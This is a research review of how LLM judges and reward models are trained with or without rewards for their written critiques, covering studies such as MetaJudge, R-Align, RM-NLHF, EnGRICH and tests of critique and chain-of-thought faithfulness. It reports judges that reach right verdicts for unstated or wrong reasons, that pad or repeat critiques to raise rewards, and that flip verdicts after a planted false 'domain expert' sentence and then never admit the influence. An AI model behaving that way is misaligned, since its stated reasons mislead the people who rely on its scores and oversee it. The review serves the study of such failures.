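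Outcome-only training still favours sound critiques if they lead to more correct verdicts. Suppose half of a judge's critiques are sound and lead to the correct verdict 90% of the time, while the other half are worthless and do so 60% of the time. The average reward is 0.75, so a sound critique earns 0.15 more than average. But if some shortcut, such as picking the longer answer, raises accuracy after worthless critiques to 85%, a sound critique earns only 0.025 more than average, and training does very little to keep the critiques sound.

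Wang and colleagues measured how often judges are right for bad reasons, using HelpSteer3, a dataset in which human annotators explain their preferences in writing. The critique was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44% of those from a specialized 7-billion-parameter judge. On a set of maths problems, correct answers with invalid working were very rare. In one illustration, a judge comparing two accounts of the French Revolution calls both factually correct and prefers the first for its structure. The human annotator also preferred the first, but because the second contained historical errors.

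In these figures, a critique is "flawed" if another language model scores it as overlapping too little with the annotators' main arguments. The researchers checked this scoring against 49 critiques they labelled by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels matched 45 of theirs when it compared each critique with a human one, but only 36 when it graded the critique directly. The sample is small, but it suggests that even a strong model needs a human critique for comparison.

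### How MetaJudge counts shared reasons

The main evidence that training itself does the damage comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* describes a procedure called MetaJudge, which works in four steps:

1. GPT-5 splits the annotators' comments on a pair of answers into "atomic" reasons, each making one specific point that someone could check against the answers. It drops vague remarks, duplicates and conflicting statements.
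2. The judge lists its own reasons, most important first, and then gives its verdict. In tests, every judge has to list the same number of reasons.
3. Another model compares the two lists and scores each match from 0 (missing, contradicted or vague) to 1 (the same point with the same evidence).
4. The procedure pairs human reasons with the judge's reasons so that the total score is as high as possible, using each reason at most once.

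Rationale consistency is the total score S divided by the number of human reasons h, averaged over all N comparisons:

rationale consistency = (1/N) Σ S / h

In one comparison, a user insists that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted Margaret Thatcher had hypnotized him. The annotators fault one answer for suggesting without evidence that Geoffrey Howe called himself "mesmerized", failing to rebut the hypnosis claim, and digressing into the difference between metaphor and fact. GPT-5 made all three points and scored 1. DeepSeek-R1 praised the digression, missed every point and preferred the wrong answer, so it scored 0. A judge that combined all three points into one reason would score only 0.33, because that reason can match only one of the annotators' reasons.

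The Qwen team built a test set of 1,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons, with an average of 4.37 human reasons each, and a second set of 207 creative-writing comparisons with different annotators. The best of 19 recent models scored only about 0.4 on the first set. Using a different model for the matching step made little difference to the scores.

### What outcome-only training did to the critiques

The researchers then trained judges from the same base model with the same pipeline, changing only the reward. They rewarded some judges for correct verdicts alone and others for correct verdicts backed by human reasons. All the training data came from HelpSteer3, so the creative-writing set also tests whether the effects carry over to another domain.

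| Rationale consistency | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2505 | 0.2385 |
| Outcome-only training | 0.2108 | 0.1677 |
| Verdict and rationale reward | 0.3718 | 0.2526 |

HelpSteer3 has 4.37 reasons per comparison, so its scores correspond to about 1.1 matched reasons per comparison before training, 0.9 after outcome-only training and 1.6 with the rationale reward. The loss from outcome-only training is fairly small on HelpSteer3, about one matched reason in every six comparisons. It is larger on creative writing, where the score fell by 30%. The rationale reward mainly prevented that decline, since it raised the creative-writing score only 0.014 above the base model's, a difference that could be noise with 207 comparisons.

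During training, the reward for correct verdicts was nearly identical in the two runs, but the scores for the explanations steadily diverged. A developer who monitored only the verdicts would have missed this divergence.

The Qwen team also had DeepSeek-R1 label each reason for seven kinds of flaw. Reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 17.76% to 61.97% of all reasons under outcome-only training, but made up only 0.05% with the rationale reward. Outcome-only training also produced more reasons that concerned only style and more that nobody could verify. The researchers suspect that the judge often picks a winner first and then praises it, but this is a guess because the labels describe only the text the judge writes.

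GPT-5 was told to keep only problems and errors when it built the lists of human reasons, so "A exceeds the word limit" could be on a list but "B stays within the word limit" probably wouldn't be. A judge that switched from criticism to praise would therefore lose rationale consistency even if its praise was specific and true. A judge rewarded for matching the lists would learn to stop praising, which probably explains much of the fall to 0.05%. Scoring the judges against lists that kept the annotators' praise would show how much of the decline in rationale consistency came from worse explanations. The lists can't explain the rise in one-sided praise under outcome-only training, though, because that judge's reward didn't use them.

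*R-Align* describes another before-and-after test. Its reference critiques explain why the better answer is better, so praise can count as a match. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts whose critiques missed the main reasons in the reference. PPE is another set of human preferences.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 40.0 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
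| Outcome-only training | 46.9 | 29.0 | 45.7 |
| Verdict and critique reward | 29.2 | 14.6 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 45.8 | 24.6 | 45.2 |
| Outcome-only training | 44.6 | 25.9 | 47.4 |
| Verdict and critique reward | 34.6 | 21.7 | 34.9 |

The results for the 14B judge fit the critics' argument well. Outcome-only training raised its accuracy on all three benchmarks, by 0.2 to 1.4 points, but its critiques got worse. The share of all comparisons with both a right verdict and a matching critique fell from 44.5% to 40.1% on HelpSteer3 and from 70.2% to 62.5% on RewardBench 2, so extra right verdicts from lucky guesses can't alone explain the increase in flawed critiques.

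The 8B judge fits this view much less well. Its rate of flawed critiques barely changed, and on RewardBench 2 the share of its judgments with both a correct verdict and a critique matching the reference rose from 62.4% to 66.1%. Outcome-only training can evidently degrade critiques, but doesn't always. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference critiques, using the annotators' comments for HelpSteer3, and also decided which critiques matched, so these figures partly measure agreement with Gemini.

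### A reward for right verdicts with human reasons

The reward in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* multiplies two numbers. The first is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The second is the average precision of the judge's list of reasons, a measure from research on search engines that is higher when good results come near the top:

average precision = (1/h) Σ (matches among the first k reasons) / k

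The sum covers only the ranks k at which the judge's reason matches a human one. Suppose the annotators gave four reasons, and the judge's first, third and fourth reasons match three of them. The precision values at those ranks are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, which add up to 2.42, and dividing by four gives 0.60. The reward is 0.60 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the three matches were at ranks 1, 2 and 3, the reward for a right verdict would be 0.75, so the scoring encourages the judge to put the most important points first.

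Adding more reasons to the end of the list doesn't lower this score and may raise it, and the training runs had no fixed limit on the number of reasons. The tests did fix the number, so longer lists can't explain the gains in rationale consistency, but the incentive is still a weakness. Wang and colleagues ran into a similar problem. When they rewarded a judge for the share of human points it covered, it wrote too many points, and its benchmark accuracy fell. They switched to an F1 score, which also penalizes unmatched points. Even then, in long training runs the judge began repeating critiques, which raised its critique reward while its verdict reward fell. To address this, they had the scoring model check for repetition first. Rewarding critiques can therefore make verdicts worse, although by that stage the reward no longer measured the quality of the critiques.

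Multiplying the two numbers also means that a right verdict gets a reward of 0 if none of its reasons match, whereas the 1 + λq reward that Li and colleagues use always gives a right verdict at least 1. Suppose a judge samples four judgments of one pair. The first two have right verdicts, with critique grades of 0.60 and 0, and the other two have wrong verdicts.

| Judgment | Multiplied reward | Relative to average | 1 + 0.5q reward | Relative to average |
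|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, grade 0.60 | 0.60 | +0.45 | 1.30 | +0.725 |
| Right verdict, grade 0 | 0 | −0.15 | 1.00 | +0.425 |
| Wrong verdict (each of two) | 0 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.575 |

With the multiplied reward, training discourages the second judgment as strongly as the wrong ones. That makes sense if the verdict was a lucky guess, but not if it rested on a valid reason missing from the annotators' list, which has about four reasons and will sometimes omit a good one.

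The Qwen team also tried rewarding the reasons alone. The judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons, because the reward did not require the two to agree. Wang and colleagues tested a milder change, rewarding good critiques even when the verdict was wrong. This lowered their judge's average accuracy by only 0.6 points, but the quality of its critiques stagnated or declined late in training.

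### Whether the verdicts improve too

In the Qwen experiments, judges trained with the rationale reward were also more accurate than the outcome-only judges.

| Accuracy (%) | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, outcome-only | 83.6 | 70.0 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, with rationale reward | 86.7 | 79.1 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, outcome-only | 84.9 | 75.7 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, with rationale reward | 87.1 | 82.0 | 84.6 |

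Most of the gain is on JudgeBench, whose difficult questions require a judge to check which answer is correct. This fits the researchers' explanation that outcome-only training lets the judge stop checking carefully. The gain also qualifies the claim that accuracy hides the damage, because the two rewards produced the same accuracy on the training data but different accuracy on harder and less familiar comparisons. A developer who tests widely enough might therefore notice the problem without reading any critiques.

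The Qwen team next trained a language model with each of the two 30B judges. On the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended prompts, the model trained with the outcome-only judge scored 62.0% and the model trained with the other judge scored 69.1%. The gap was smaller on the benchmark's hard prompts, where the same two models scored 19.1% and 21.2%, and the confidence intervals overlap.

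*R-Align* compares two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies were within a point of each other on three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had critiques that missed the main reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. A language model trained with Qwen3-14B as judge kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got worse even as its reward rose. The bad critiques may have been a warning sign, but the judges also differ in size and training, so this comparison can't establish that critique quality caused the difference.

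### Two ways to use a small set of human critiques

Most preference data has no written reasons, which limits how widely a developer can use a reward like the Qwen team's. Wang and colleagues address this with a method called RM-NLHF. They had about 36,000 comparisons with human critiques and 128,000 without. When a comparison has a human critique, a right verdict gets a reward of 1, plus a bonus if the F1 score of the judge's critique against the human arguments is above 0.5. They train a second model, MetaRM, to predict this reward from the answers and the judge's critique, and use its predictions for the comparisons without human critiques. They keep updating MetaRM as the judge trains, because its predictions would otherwise get less accurate as the judge's writing changes.

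The second model was necessary. When the researchers gave the critique bonus only where human critiques existed and rewarded verdicts alone elsewhere, the judge did worse than it did with outcome-only training on all the data. They attribute this to inconsistent rewards.

With MetaRM, the 7B judge was more accurate than an outcome-only version on all seven benchmarks. The published table gives averages of 64.8% and 61.6%, but the seven scores for the MetaRM judge average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points instead of 3.2. Its critiques were also more varied, with 4,436 different verbs and adjectives compared with 1,633 for the outcome-only judge, which relied more on words such as "comprehensive" and "clear". The outcome-only judge's wording looks like the same drift towards generic praise, and measuring it by counting words doesn't require a list of human reasons.

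Li and colleagues object that MetaRM reduces a human critique to a single number. Their method, EnGRICH, keeps more of the detail:

1. A checklist writer learns from 12,000 human critiques to list up to five points that a good critique of a given pair should make.
2. A verifier checks the judge's critique against each point, which gives the grade q.
3. The checklist writer goes on learning from another 48,000 pairs without critiques. It earns more when its checklists give higher grades to critiques with right verdicts than to those with wrong ones.
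4. If all eight of the judge's attempts at a pair are wrong, it sees the checklist and the verifier's findings for one attempt, but not the right answer, and tries again. If the new verdict is right, the new judgment replaces the old one in training.

After training, the judge works without the checklist writer or the verifier. Li and colleagues compared EnGRICH with their own versions of the other methods. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

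| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only GRPO | 65.93% | 67.44% |
| Qwen team's multiplied reward | 65.86% | 66.60% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.25% | 67.21% |
| EnGRICH | 69.22% | 70.32% |

The studies agree that rewarding critiques improves them. Removing the critique reward raised the share of EnGRICH's right verdicts that had an unreliable critique from 28.1% to 34.2% on Qwen3-4B. The studies differ on accuracy, because neither of the older methods clearly beat outcome-only training in this comparison. The multiplied reward needs human reasons for every pair, so it could use only 12,000 of the 60,000 pairs. Roughly matching the outcome-only judge with a fifth of the data may be a good result. RM-NLHF used all 60,000, so a lack of usable pairs doesn't explain its result. The results may also reflect the use of smaller models than the Qwen team's and training that changed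 only a small set of added weights.

The downstream results conflict as well. Li and colleagues trained a language model with each judge and tested it on Arena Hard's creative-writing prompts. The model scored 18.9 with the judge trained on the multiplied reward and 19.2 with the outcome-only judge, so the 7-point advantage the Qwen team found did not reappear. With the EnGRICH judge, it scored 21.4.

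EnGRICH's advantage comes only partly from the critique reward. Removing that reward on Qwen3-4B lowered average accuracy by 2.3 points. Freezing the checklist writer after it had learned from the human critiques lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, to about the level of RM-NLHF. Good checklists seem to depend on both the human critiques and further training with ordinary preference labels.

Based on these studies, a critique reward probably improves agreement with human reasons, and it is unlikely to reduce accuracy much if the developer guards against repetition and padding. It is less certain whether the reward raises accuracy, because the estimates range from a slight loss to a gain of 6 points.

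### Extra information and neglected critiques

In the Qwen experiments, the outcome-only judge was trained on which answer people preferred, while the improved judge was also trained on several human reasons for each preference. The two judges therefore differed in how much human information they received as well as in their reward. Critiques from a stronger model complicate the case for joint training in a similar way.

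The extra information could explain more of the gap in some results than in others. On HelpSteer3, the two trained judges ended 0.161 apart in rationale consistency. The outcome-only judge's decline from the base model accounts for only 0.040 of that gap. The other 0.121 is the other judge's improvement, which the extra information could explain. On creative writing, the decline accounts for 0.071 of a 0.085 gap. Extra information can't explain a decline, since the outcome-only judge had more information after training than before. The drop below the base model is therefore better evidence of damage than the gap between the two trained judges.

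Information alone doesn't produce the gains, either. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to imitate human critiques, its average accuracy fell. A fairer test of the Qwen team's reward would train two judges with the same human reasons, using them as a reward for one and as text to imitate for the other.

The judges trained with the rationale reward were more accurate and wrote better explanations than the outcome-only judges, so these results do not show a trade-off between the two. The outcome-only judges' critiques got worse because the reward did not score them, and leaving them out of the reward did not improve accuracy.

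### What "deceptive alignment" means in this research

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* calls its central problem, judges that give the right verdict for the wrong reasons, "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, the phrase usually refers to a model that behaves as its developers want during training so that it can pursue different goals later. The paper's experiments do not test for goals or intentions, so "spurious correctness", the term in *R-Align*, is a better description.

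Rationale consistency cannot establish that a judge reached its verdict for "the wrong reasons". It compares the reasons a judge writes with the reasons people wrote, and either may differ from what produced the verdict. A judge that always picks the longer answer could still score 1 if it wrote the same reasons as the annotators, while one that chose on a valid ground they overlooked, and stated it accurately, would score 0. A reward for matching human reasons would therefore favour the first judge, even though only the second reported its actual reasons.

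In all of these experiments, the judge writes its reasons before its verdict, but the reasons don't necessarily determine the verdict. The judge that the Qwen team rewarded only for its reasons still reached verdicts that those reasons didn't support.

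## Whether the critique determines the score

If a judge's score depends on its critique, a critique that identifies one more error can make the score more accurate, as supporters of joint training hope. If the network has in effect determined the score before writing the critique, the critique can be fluent and the score correct while a reader learns nothing about how the judge reached that score.

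Critics of outcome-only training suspect that the critique often has no influence on the score. When it has none, a trade-off between critique quality and scoring accuracy would be hard to notice. A developer could train for better critiques without losing accuracy and conclude that the two objectives are compatible, even though the critiques are no more faithful than before. Developers who would rather separate the two tasks can drop the critique at scoring time, which lowers accuracy only if the critique was contributing to the score.

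### What each design guarantees

When a score head reads the prompt, the answer and the critique, all three can affect the score. But the preference loss rewards only the right ordering of answers, and a head can learn to order answers correctly without using the critique. Two judges with the same architecture and accuracy could therefore differ in how much the critique affects their scores. Suppose both give an answer 1.2 after praising it. If someone replaces the praise with a critique that calls the answer wrong, one judge might lower the score to −0.5 while the other leaves it at 1.2.

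A judge that writes its verdict as text has the same freedom, because the answers are still in its context when it generates the verdict. But the verdict is often already settled in the critique. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes a failed attempt to measure a judge's indecision from the probabilities of its verdict words. The judge's written reasoning already contained a decision, and the verdict only repeated it. If a critique ends with "so the first answer is better", a matching verdict is weak evidence that the earlier sentences influenced it.

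Some judges give verdicts that contradict their own written conclusions. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied general-purpose models judging the work of AI agents, with tools to run code and query databases. Adding one false sentence to the prompt, saying that a "domain expert" had reached the opposite verdict, overturned up to 40% of the verdicts a judge had previously got right. Another language model compared each judge's work with and without the sentence. In 67% and 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models tested, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion in writing, and then gave the opposite verdict. In one example, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had migrated correctly and still marked the job as failed. If a judge writes that it is deferring to the expert, its explanation may be faithful even though its verdict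 is wrong.

The critique's text may influence the score unless the judge scores without writing, as Yang and colleagues' image-editing judge does. Even then, the score and the critique may draw on the same features, so that a blurred edge both lowers the score and leads the language head to write "blurred". But a shared backbone doesn't ensure this, because it can hold information that doesn't affect the score.

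In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) show how large that gap can be. They tested 50 judges on a benchmark where the answer that looks better is worse. The judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time. A probe, a small classifier trained on the judges' internal activations, agreed 84.6% of the time, and still agreed 68.6% of the time after the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features. A language head that shares a backbone with the scoring head could use such information to write a good reason that played no part in the score.

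Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims: that the activations contain the information, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the information to decide. Their experiments establish the first two, but a faithful critique would require the third.

### Four ways to test the link

The simplest test is to swap critiques between answers. Suppose a judge writes that "Canberra" is the correct answer to a question about Australia's capital, then scores it 0.9. A researcher replaces this critique with the one the judge wrote for "Sydney", which says that the city is wrong. If the score falls to 0.2, it depends heavily on the critique; if it stays near 0.9, the judge relies mostly on the answer. A fall to 0.7 is ambiguous, because the new critique discusses a city the answer never mentions, and that mismatch alone might lower the score. Swapping in a critique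 of another correct answer, such as "It's Canberra", would give a baseline.

A second test cuts the critique short or removes it entirely. If a critique checks six steps of a proof and the score is the same when the text stops after the third, the rest of the critique didn't affect the score. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges mostly became less consistent when told to give a verdict without an explanation, though on the harder comparisons a few of the strongest models stayed as consistent or improved slightly. The experiment measured consistency, which can rise without any gain in accuracy, but it suggests that written explanations affect some judges much more than others.

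Inserting an error tests whether wrong reasoning constrains what a model writes next, which *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes from whether the model needs its reasoning. A judge may be able to check 12 × 15 without a critique and yet follow a critique that gets it wrong. Suppose a researcher changes 180 to 190 in the critique "12 × 15 = 180, as the answer states". A judge that follows its critique should then mark the answer of 180 wrong.

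Any odd edit might change a judge's verdict, so this test needs controls. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) counts a change only if the model moves to the specific answer that the edit implies. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) adds a placebo, an edit that preserves the meaning. In the example, the placebo could write 180 as "one hundred and eighty". If 40 verdicts in 100 change after the error and 30 change after the placebo, the error accounts for only about 10 of the 40 changes.

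The last test changes the answer and keeps the critique the same. If a critique praises an answer's bullet points, a researcher can remove them and score the answer again to test whether they affected the score. Of the four tests, only this one works on a judge that writes nothing when it scores.

Rewriting an answer to remove its bullet points usually changes other things that can affect the score. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by rewriting twice. Suppose the original answer scores 5.0, a rewrite without bullets scores 4.4, and a second rewrite that restores the bullets scores 4.7. Both rewrites carry the side effects of rewriting, so the fairer estimate of the bullets' effect is 0.3 (4.7 − 4.4) instead of 0.6 (5.0 − 4.4).

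Tests that damage a critique to see whether the score changes make poor training rewards. *CRoS* (2026) examines models rewarded when damage to their reasoning changes their answer. Models rewarded for sensitivity to missing text wrote shorter, less informative reasoning, which left their answers closer to guesses. Models rewarded for sensitivity to inserted errors explored less and corrected themselves less often. These models were solving problems, but a judge trained this way could learn the same behaviors. Its critiques would then appear more influential because it had stopped checking them.

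### Changing the label and keeping the text

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether judges rationalize by changing only information that shouldn't matter. The judges compared two summaries of a document. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both as paraphrases, so their content gave little reason to prefer either. There were five conditions:

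1. The summaries had no labels.
2. The labels attributed one to a language model and the other to an older, non-neural program.
3. The same labels were the other way round.
4. The labels were credible-looking badges with no information in them.
5. The judge saw the reversed labels, gave its verdict, and then saw the original ones.

Tapwal and colleagues used five general-purpose models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as judges, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and tested three kinds of prompt. In the first, they asked for a verdict with a short explanation. In the second, they asked the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before giving its verdict. In the third, which they call Proof-Before-Preference, they had the judge write notes with quotations, barred it from editing them, and then told it to score from the notes alone. They also padded one summary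 with redundant text to see whether the judges would prefer it.

| Range across the five judges | Direct verdict | Criteria first | Locked notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the summaries equal when there were no labels | About 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Changed the verdict after seeing the original labels | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift towards the padded summary, in percentage points | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |
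| Explanations whose wording favoured the padding | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |

The most useful result is that judges were more susceptible to padding when they considered criteria first than when they gave a verdict directly. Writing reasons before a verdict evidently doesn't make the verdict follow from the evidence. A judge can treat extra length as a sign of completeness, then cite completeness as the reason for its verdict.

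Locking the notes helped a great deal, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge uses only the notes, because the prompt still shows the summaries and their labels and only instructs the judge to ignore them. Asking a judge to reconsider may also change its verdict regardless of the labels, so part of the 76 to 85% could come from the second request.

Other results are harder to interpret. With the direct prompt and the original labels, all of the measured movement in verdicts was towards the summary that the labels favoured, but with reversed labels almost none was. A judge that followed labels would have moved towards the favoured summary both times. These figures also show only the direction of the movement, so a tiny shift can get the maximum score of 1.

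The evidence that explanations changed while verdicts stayed the same is the weakest part. Tapwal and colleagues report distances of 0.75 to 0.81 between such explanations, on a scale where 0 means identical and 0.5 means unrelated. These figures are hard to believe, because they would make two explanations of one verdict on the same texts further apart than unrelated ones, and the distances in the padding test were only 0.08 to 0.28. The higher figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, a measure the paper also defines.

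The experiments cover only summaries and report no confidence intervals or repeated runs. Tapwal and colleagues treat stability when labels change as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. A judge that always chose the first summary would be perfectly stable, but its explanations could still be invented.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at what judges leave out of their explanations. They labelled one answer as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, the swap shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points, and its explanations never mentioned the dates. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between pieces of creative writing shifted by 71 points, and its explanations never mentioned the dates either.

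The earlier study *The Silent Judge* (2025) found no acknowledgment of such labels, but here there were exceptions. On factual questions, 57% of Qwen3-235B's explanations and 46% of Gemma-3-27B's mentioned the dates. Their choices still shifted by 32 and 37 points, so mentioning the dates didn't remove the bias. On creative writing, 5% and 0% of their explanations mentioned the dates.

This study required the judges to give their choice before their reason. The written reason therefore cannot have produced the choice, so these results provide little evidence about a judge that writes its critique first. Like the judges in the other two label experiments, these were general-purpose models following a prompt, without joint training on critiques and preferences.

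### An explainer trained on edited answers

Editing answers can also provide a training signal. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a separate model to explain the preferences of an existing score-only reward model. The reward model stays fixed throughout:

1. The explainer learns to imitate GPT-4o's explanations of why one answer scored higher than another.
2. It proposes several explanations for each new pair, such as "Presents the answer in a cleaner, more organized format."
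3. Another language model adds that feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
4. The reward model scores both edited answers. The explanation passes if the first score rises and the second falls.
5. DPO trains the explainer to prefer explanations that pass.

He and colleagues measure faithfulness by the pass rate. They also measure how well an explanation predicts the reward model's preference. A language model reads one explanation and the two answers, then picks the answer that better fits the explanation. The prediction is correct if the reward model preferred that answer.

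The table gives both measures as percentages for three reward models. The explainer is Qwen3-4B, and the older method's explanations come from a fixed list of attributes.

| Source of explanations | FsfairX: pass | FsfairX: predict | Skywork: pass | Skywork: predict | RM-Mistral: pass | RM-Mistral: predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | 21.1 | 74.5 | 23.1 | 72.1 | 19.2 | 73.7 |
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 74.6 | 35.0 | 79.2 | 38.1 | 76.9 |
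| Explainer before DPO | 32.3 | 73.6 | 27.1 | 60.8 | 38.0 | 78.5 |
| Explainer after DPO | 48.4 | 91.6 | 41.4 | 86.2 | 42.9 | 86.8 |

DPO raised both the faithfulness of explanations and how well they predicted preferences for every combination of three explainers and three reward models, but the two measures don't always rise together. On FsfairX, GPT-4o's explanations passed the faithfulness test far more often than the older method's but predicted preferences no better. On Skywork, the explainer before DPO was more faithful than the older method but 11 points worse at prediction. This can happen because a feature can predict a score without causing it. If long answers usually have headings, "uses headings" will predict the choices of a reward model that responds only to length.

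Some of the joint improvement may come from how the explanations are filtered. Before any editing, a language model discards explanations whose feature isn't clearly stronger in the higher-scoring answer. The remaining explanations therefore point to the preferred answer, which is what the prediction test measures.

An explanation can also pass without being faithful, because any movement in the right direction counts, however small, and an edit can change more than the intended feature. In one example, the question is why cattle can fly, and the proposed explanation is that the reward model favours answering directly before giving context. The editor put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start of a confused answer, and its score rose from 0.297 to 3.031. The reward model may have responded to the directness or to the addition of a clear, correct statement.

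The main limit for the question of a trade-off is that prediction accuracy here measures agreement with the reward model, not scoring accuracy. The explainer is counted as right when it agrees with the reward model, even if people would have preferred the other answer. The explainer also has its own weights, so learning to explain couldn't have made the reward model's scores worse. The results show that training can make explanations more faithful and more predictive at once, but not that one network could do this while also learning to score.

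Faithful explanations may still improve scoring indirectly. He and colleagues used the explainer to find features that attracted high rewards without improving answers, such as padding and a more confident tone. They added these features to rejected answers and fine-tuned the reward models on the resulting pairs. FsfairX's average on a test of such weaknesses rose from 70.2% to 77.8%, compared with 74.8% after training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. General accuracy changed little, with JudgeBench results moving by between −1.3 and +1.7 points across the three reward models.

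### The dispute over written reasoning

Much of the argument about whether written reasoning explains a decision comes from research on language models answering questions, not judges scoring answers. One side holds that models often settle on an answer before they write the reasoning for it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a simple probe could predict a model's final answer from its activations before the model wrote any reasoning. When the researchers pushed the activations towards a wrong answer, the model often switched to it. Its reasoning then sometimes relied on false premises that supported the new answer, and sometimes on premises that didn't support it.

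Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, intervened on the reasoning text instead. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Einstein appeared in over 99% of ordinary responses. They then began the model's reasoning with a sentence telling it to leave Einstein out. The "extreme" version gave hatred of humans as the reason, and the "plausible" version said that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. Afterwards they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein. The table gives averages over 50 such questions.

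| Model | Still listed the item, extreme | Still listed the item, plausible | Admitted the influence, extreme | Admitted the influence, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The models usually gave an unrelated reason, such as wanting scientists from a variety of fields, instead of admitting the influence. Qwen3-235B, however, admitted the plausible influence in most cases. The admission rates for DeepSeek-R1 may be too low. There were as many follow-up questions as insertions, so some questions seem to have asked why the model had omitted an item it had listed.

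The experiment supports the conclusion that text in the reasoning can strongly affect a model's answer, so a critique written before the score could influence it. It also supports the conclusion that a model's later account of its answer is unreliable, which is a problem for anyone who asks a judge to explain a score it has already given. However, a model that follows an instruction inserted into its reasoning might still make little use of the reasoning it would normally have written.

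*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) rejects a common argument that chain-of-thought reasoning is unfaithful. In the usual test, researchers add a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A." If the model switches to A and its reasoning doesn't mention the professor, they call the reasoning unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava reply that any short account of a large computation has to leave things out, so an omission may only make the reasoning incomplete.

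They first reproduced the pessimistic result, with the test labelling at least 80% of cases unfaithful in three small models. But when they replaced the supposedly unfaithful reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model, so the reasoning had affected the answer in those cases.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled the reasoning repeatedly to see whether at least one attempt would mention the hint. With the professor hint, one model did so within 16 attempts nearly 90% of the time. A 13% chance per attempt would be enough to produce that rate, so a user, who normally sees one attempt, might still rarely see the hint mentioned. For two other kinds of hint, repeated sampling made little difference in the small models. Zaman and Srivastava take this contrast as evidence that the mentions are not just luck, but repeated sampling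 would also make little difference if the chance per attempt were very low.

Their best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which divides a hint's effect into two parts. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.20 without the hint.

1. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises the probability to 0.35. The direct effect is 0.15.
2. Removing the hint but using the reasoning the model wrote under its influence raises the probability to 0.50. The indirect effect, through the reasoning, is 0.30.

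With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. Its size relative to the direct effect varied between models and tasks. The language model they used to detect mentions of the hint was often wrong, so they repeated the first set of tests using only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

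Zaman and Srivastava show that reasoning can affect an answer even when it omits an influence on that answer, but they don't show that a reader could identify the influence from the reasoning. Suppose padding an answer leads a judge to write that it is "more thorough", and deleting that phrase would lower the score. The critique then affects the score, but a reader couldn't tell that the padding had produced the phrase without removing the padding and running the judge again.

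## Whether larger models escape the trade-off

Two objectives that share a backbone compete partly for capacity. A small backbone may have to drop a feature that helps the critique to keep one that helps the score, while a larger backbone can represent both. If limited capacity causes most of the interference, the trade-off should shrink as judges get larger. Each comparison of judges covers only two or three model sizes, so most of the evidence on the effect of size comes from networks that learn several languages or several kinds of data at once.

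### Why more room should help

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) make the capacity argument precise in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They analyse a network in which several tasks share one layer and each task needs its own features. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task in the training data multiplied by how much of the task's output the feature accounts for. The best layer with room for N features keeps the N with the highest utility.

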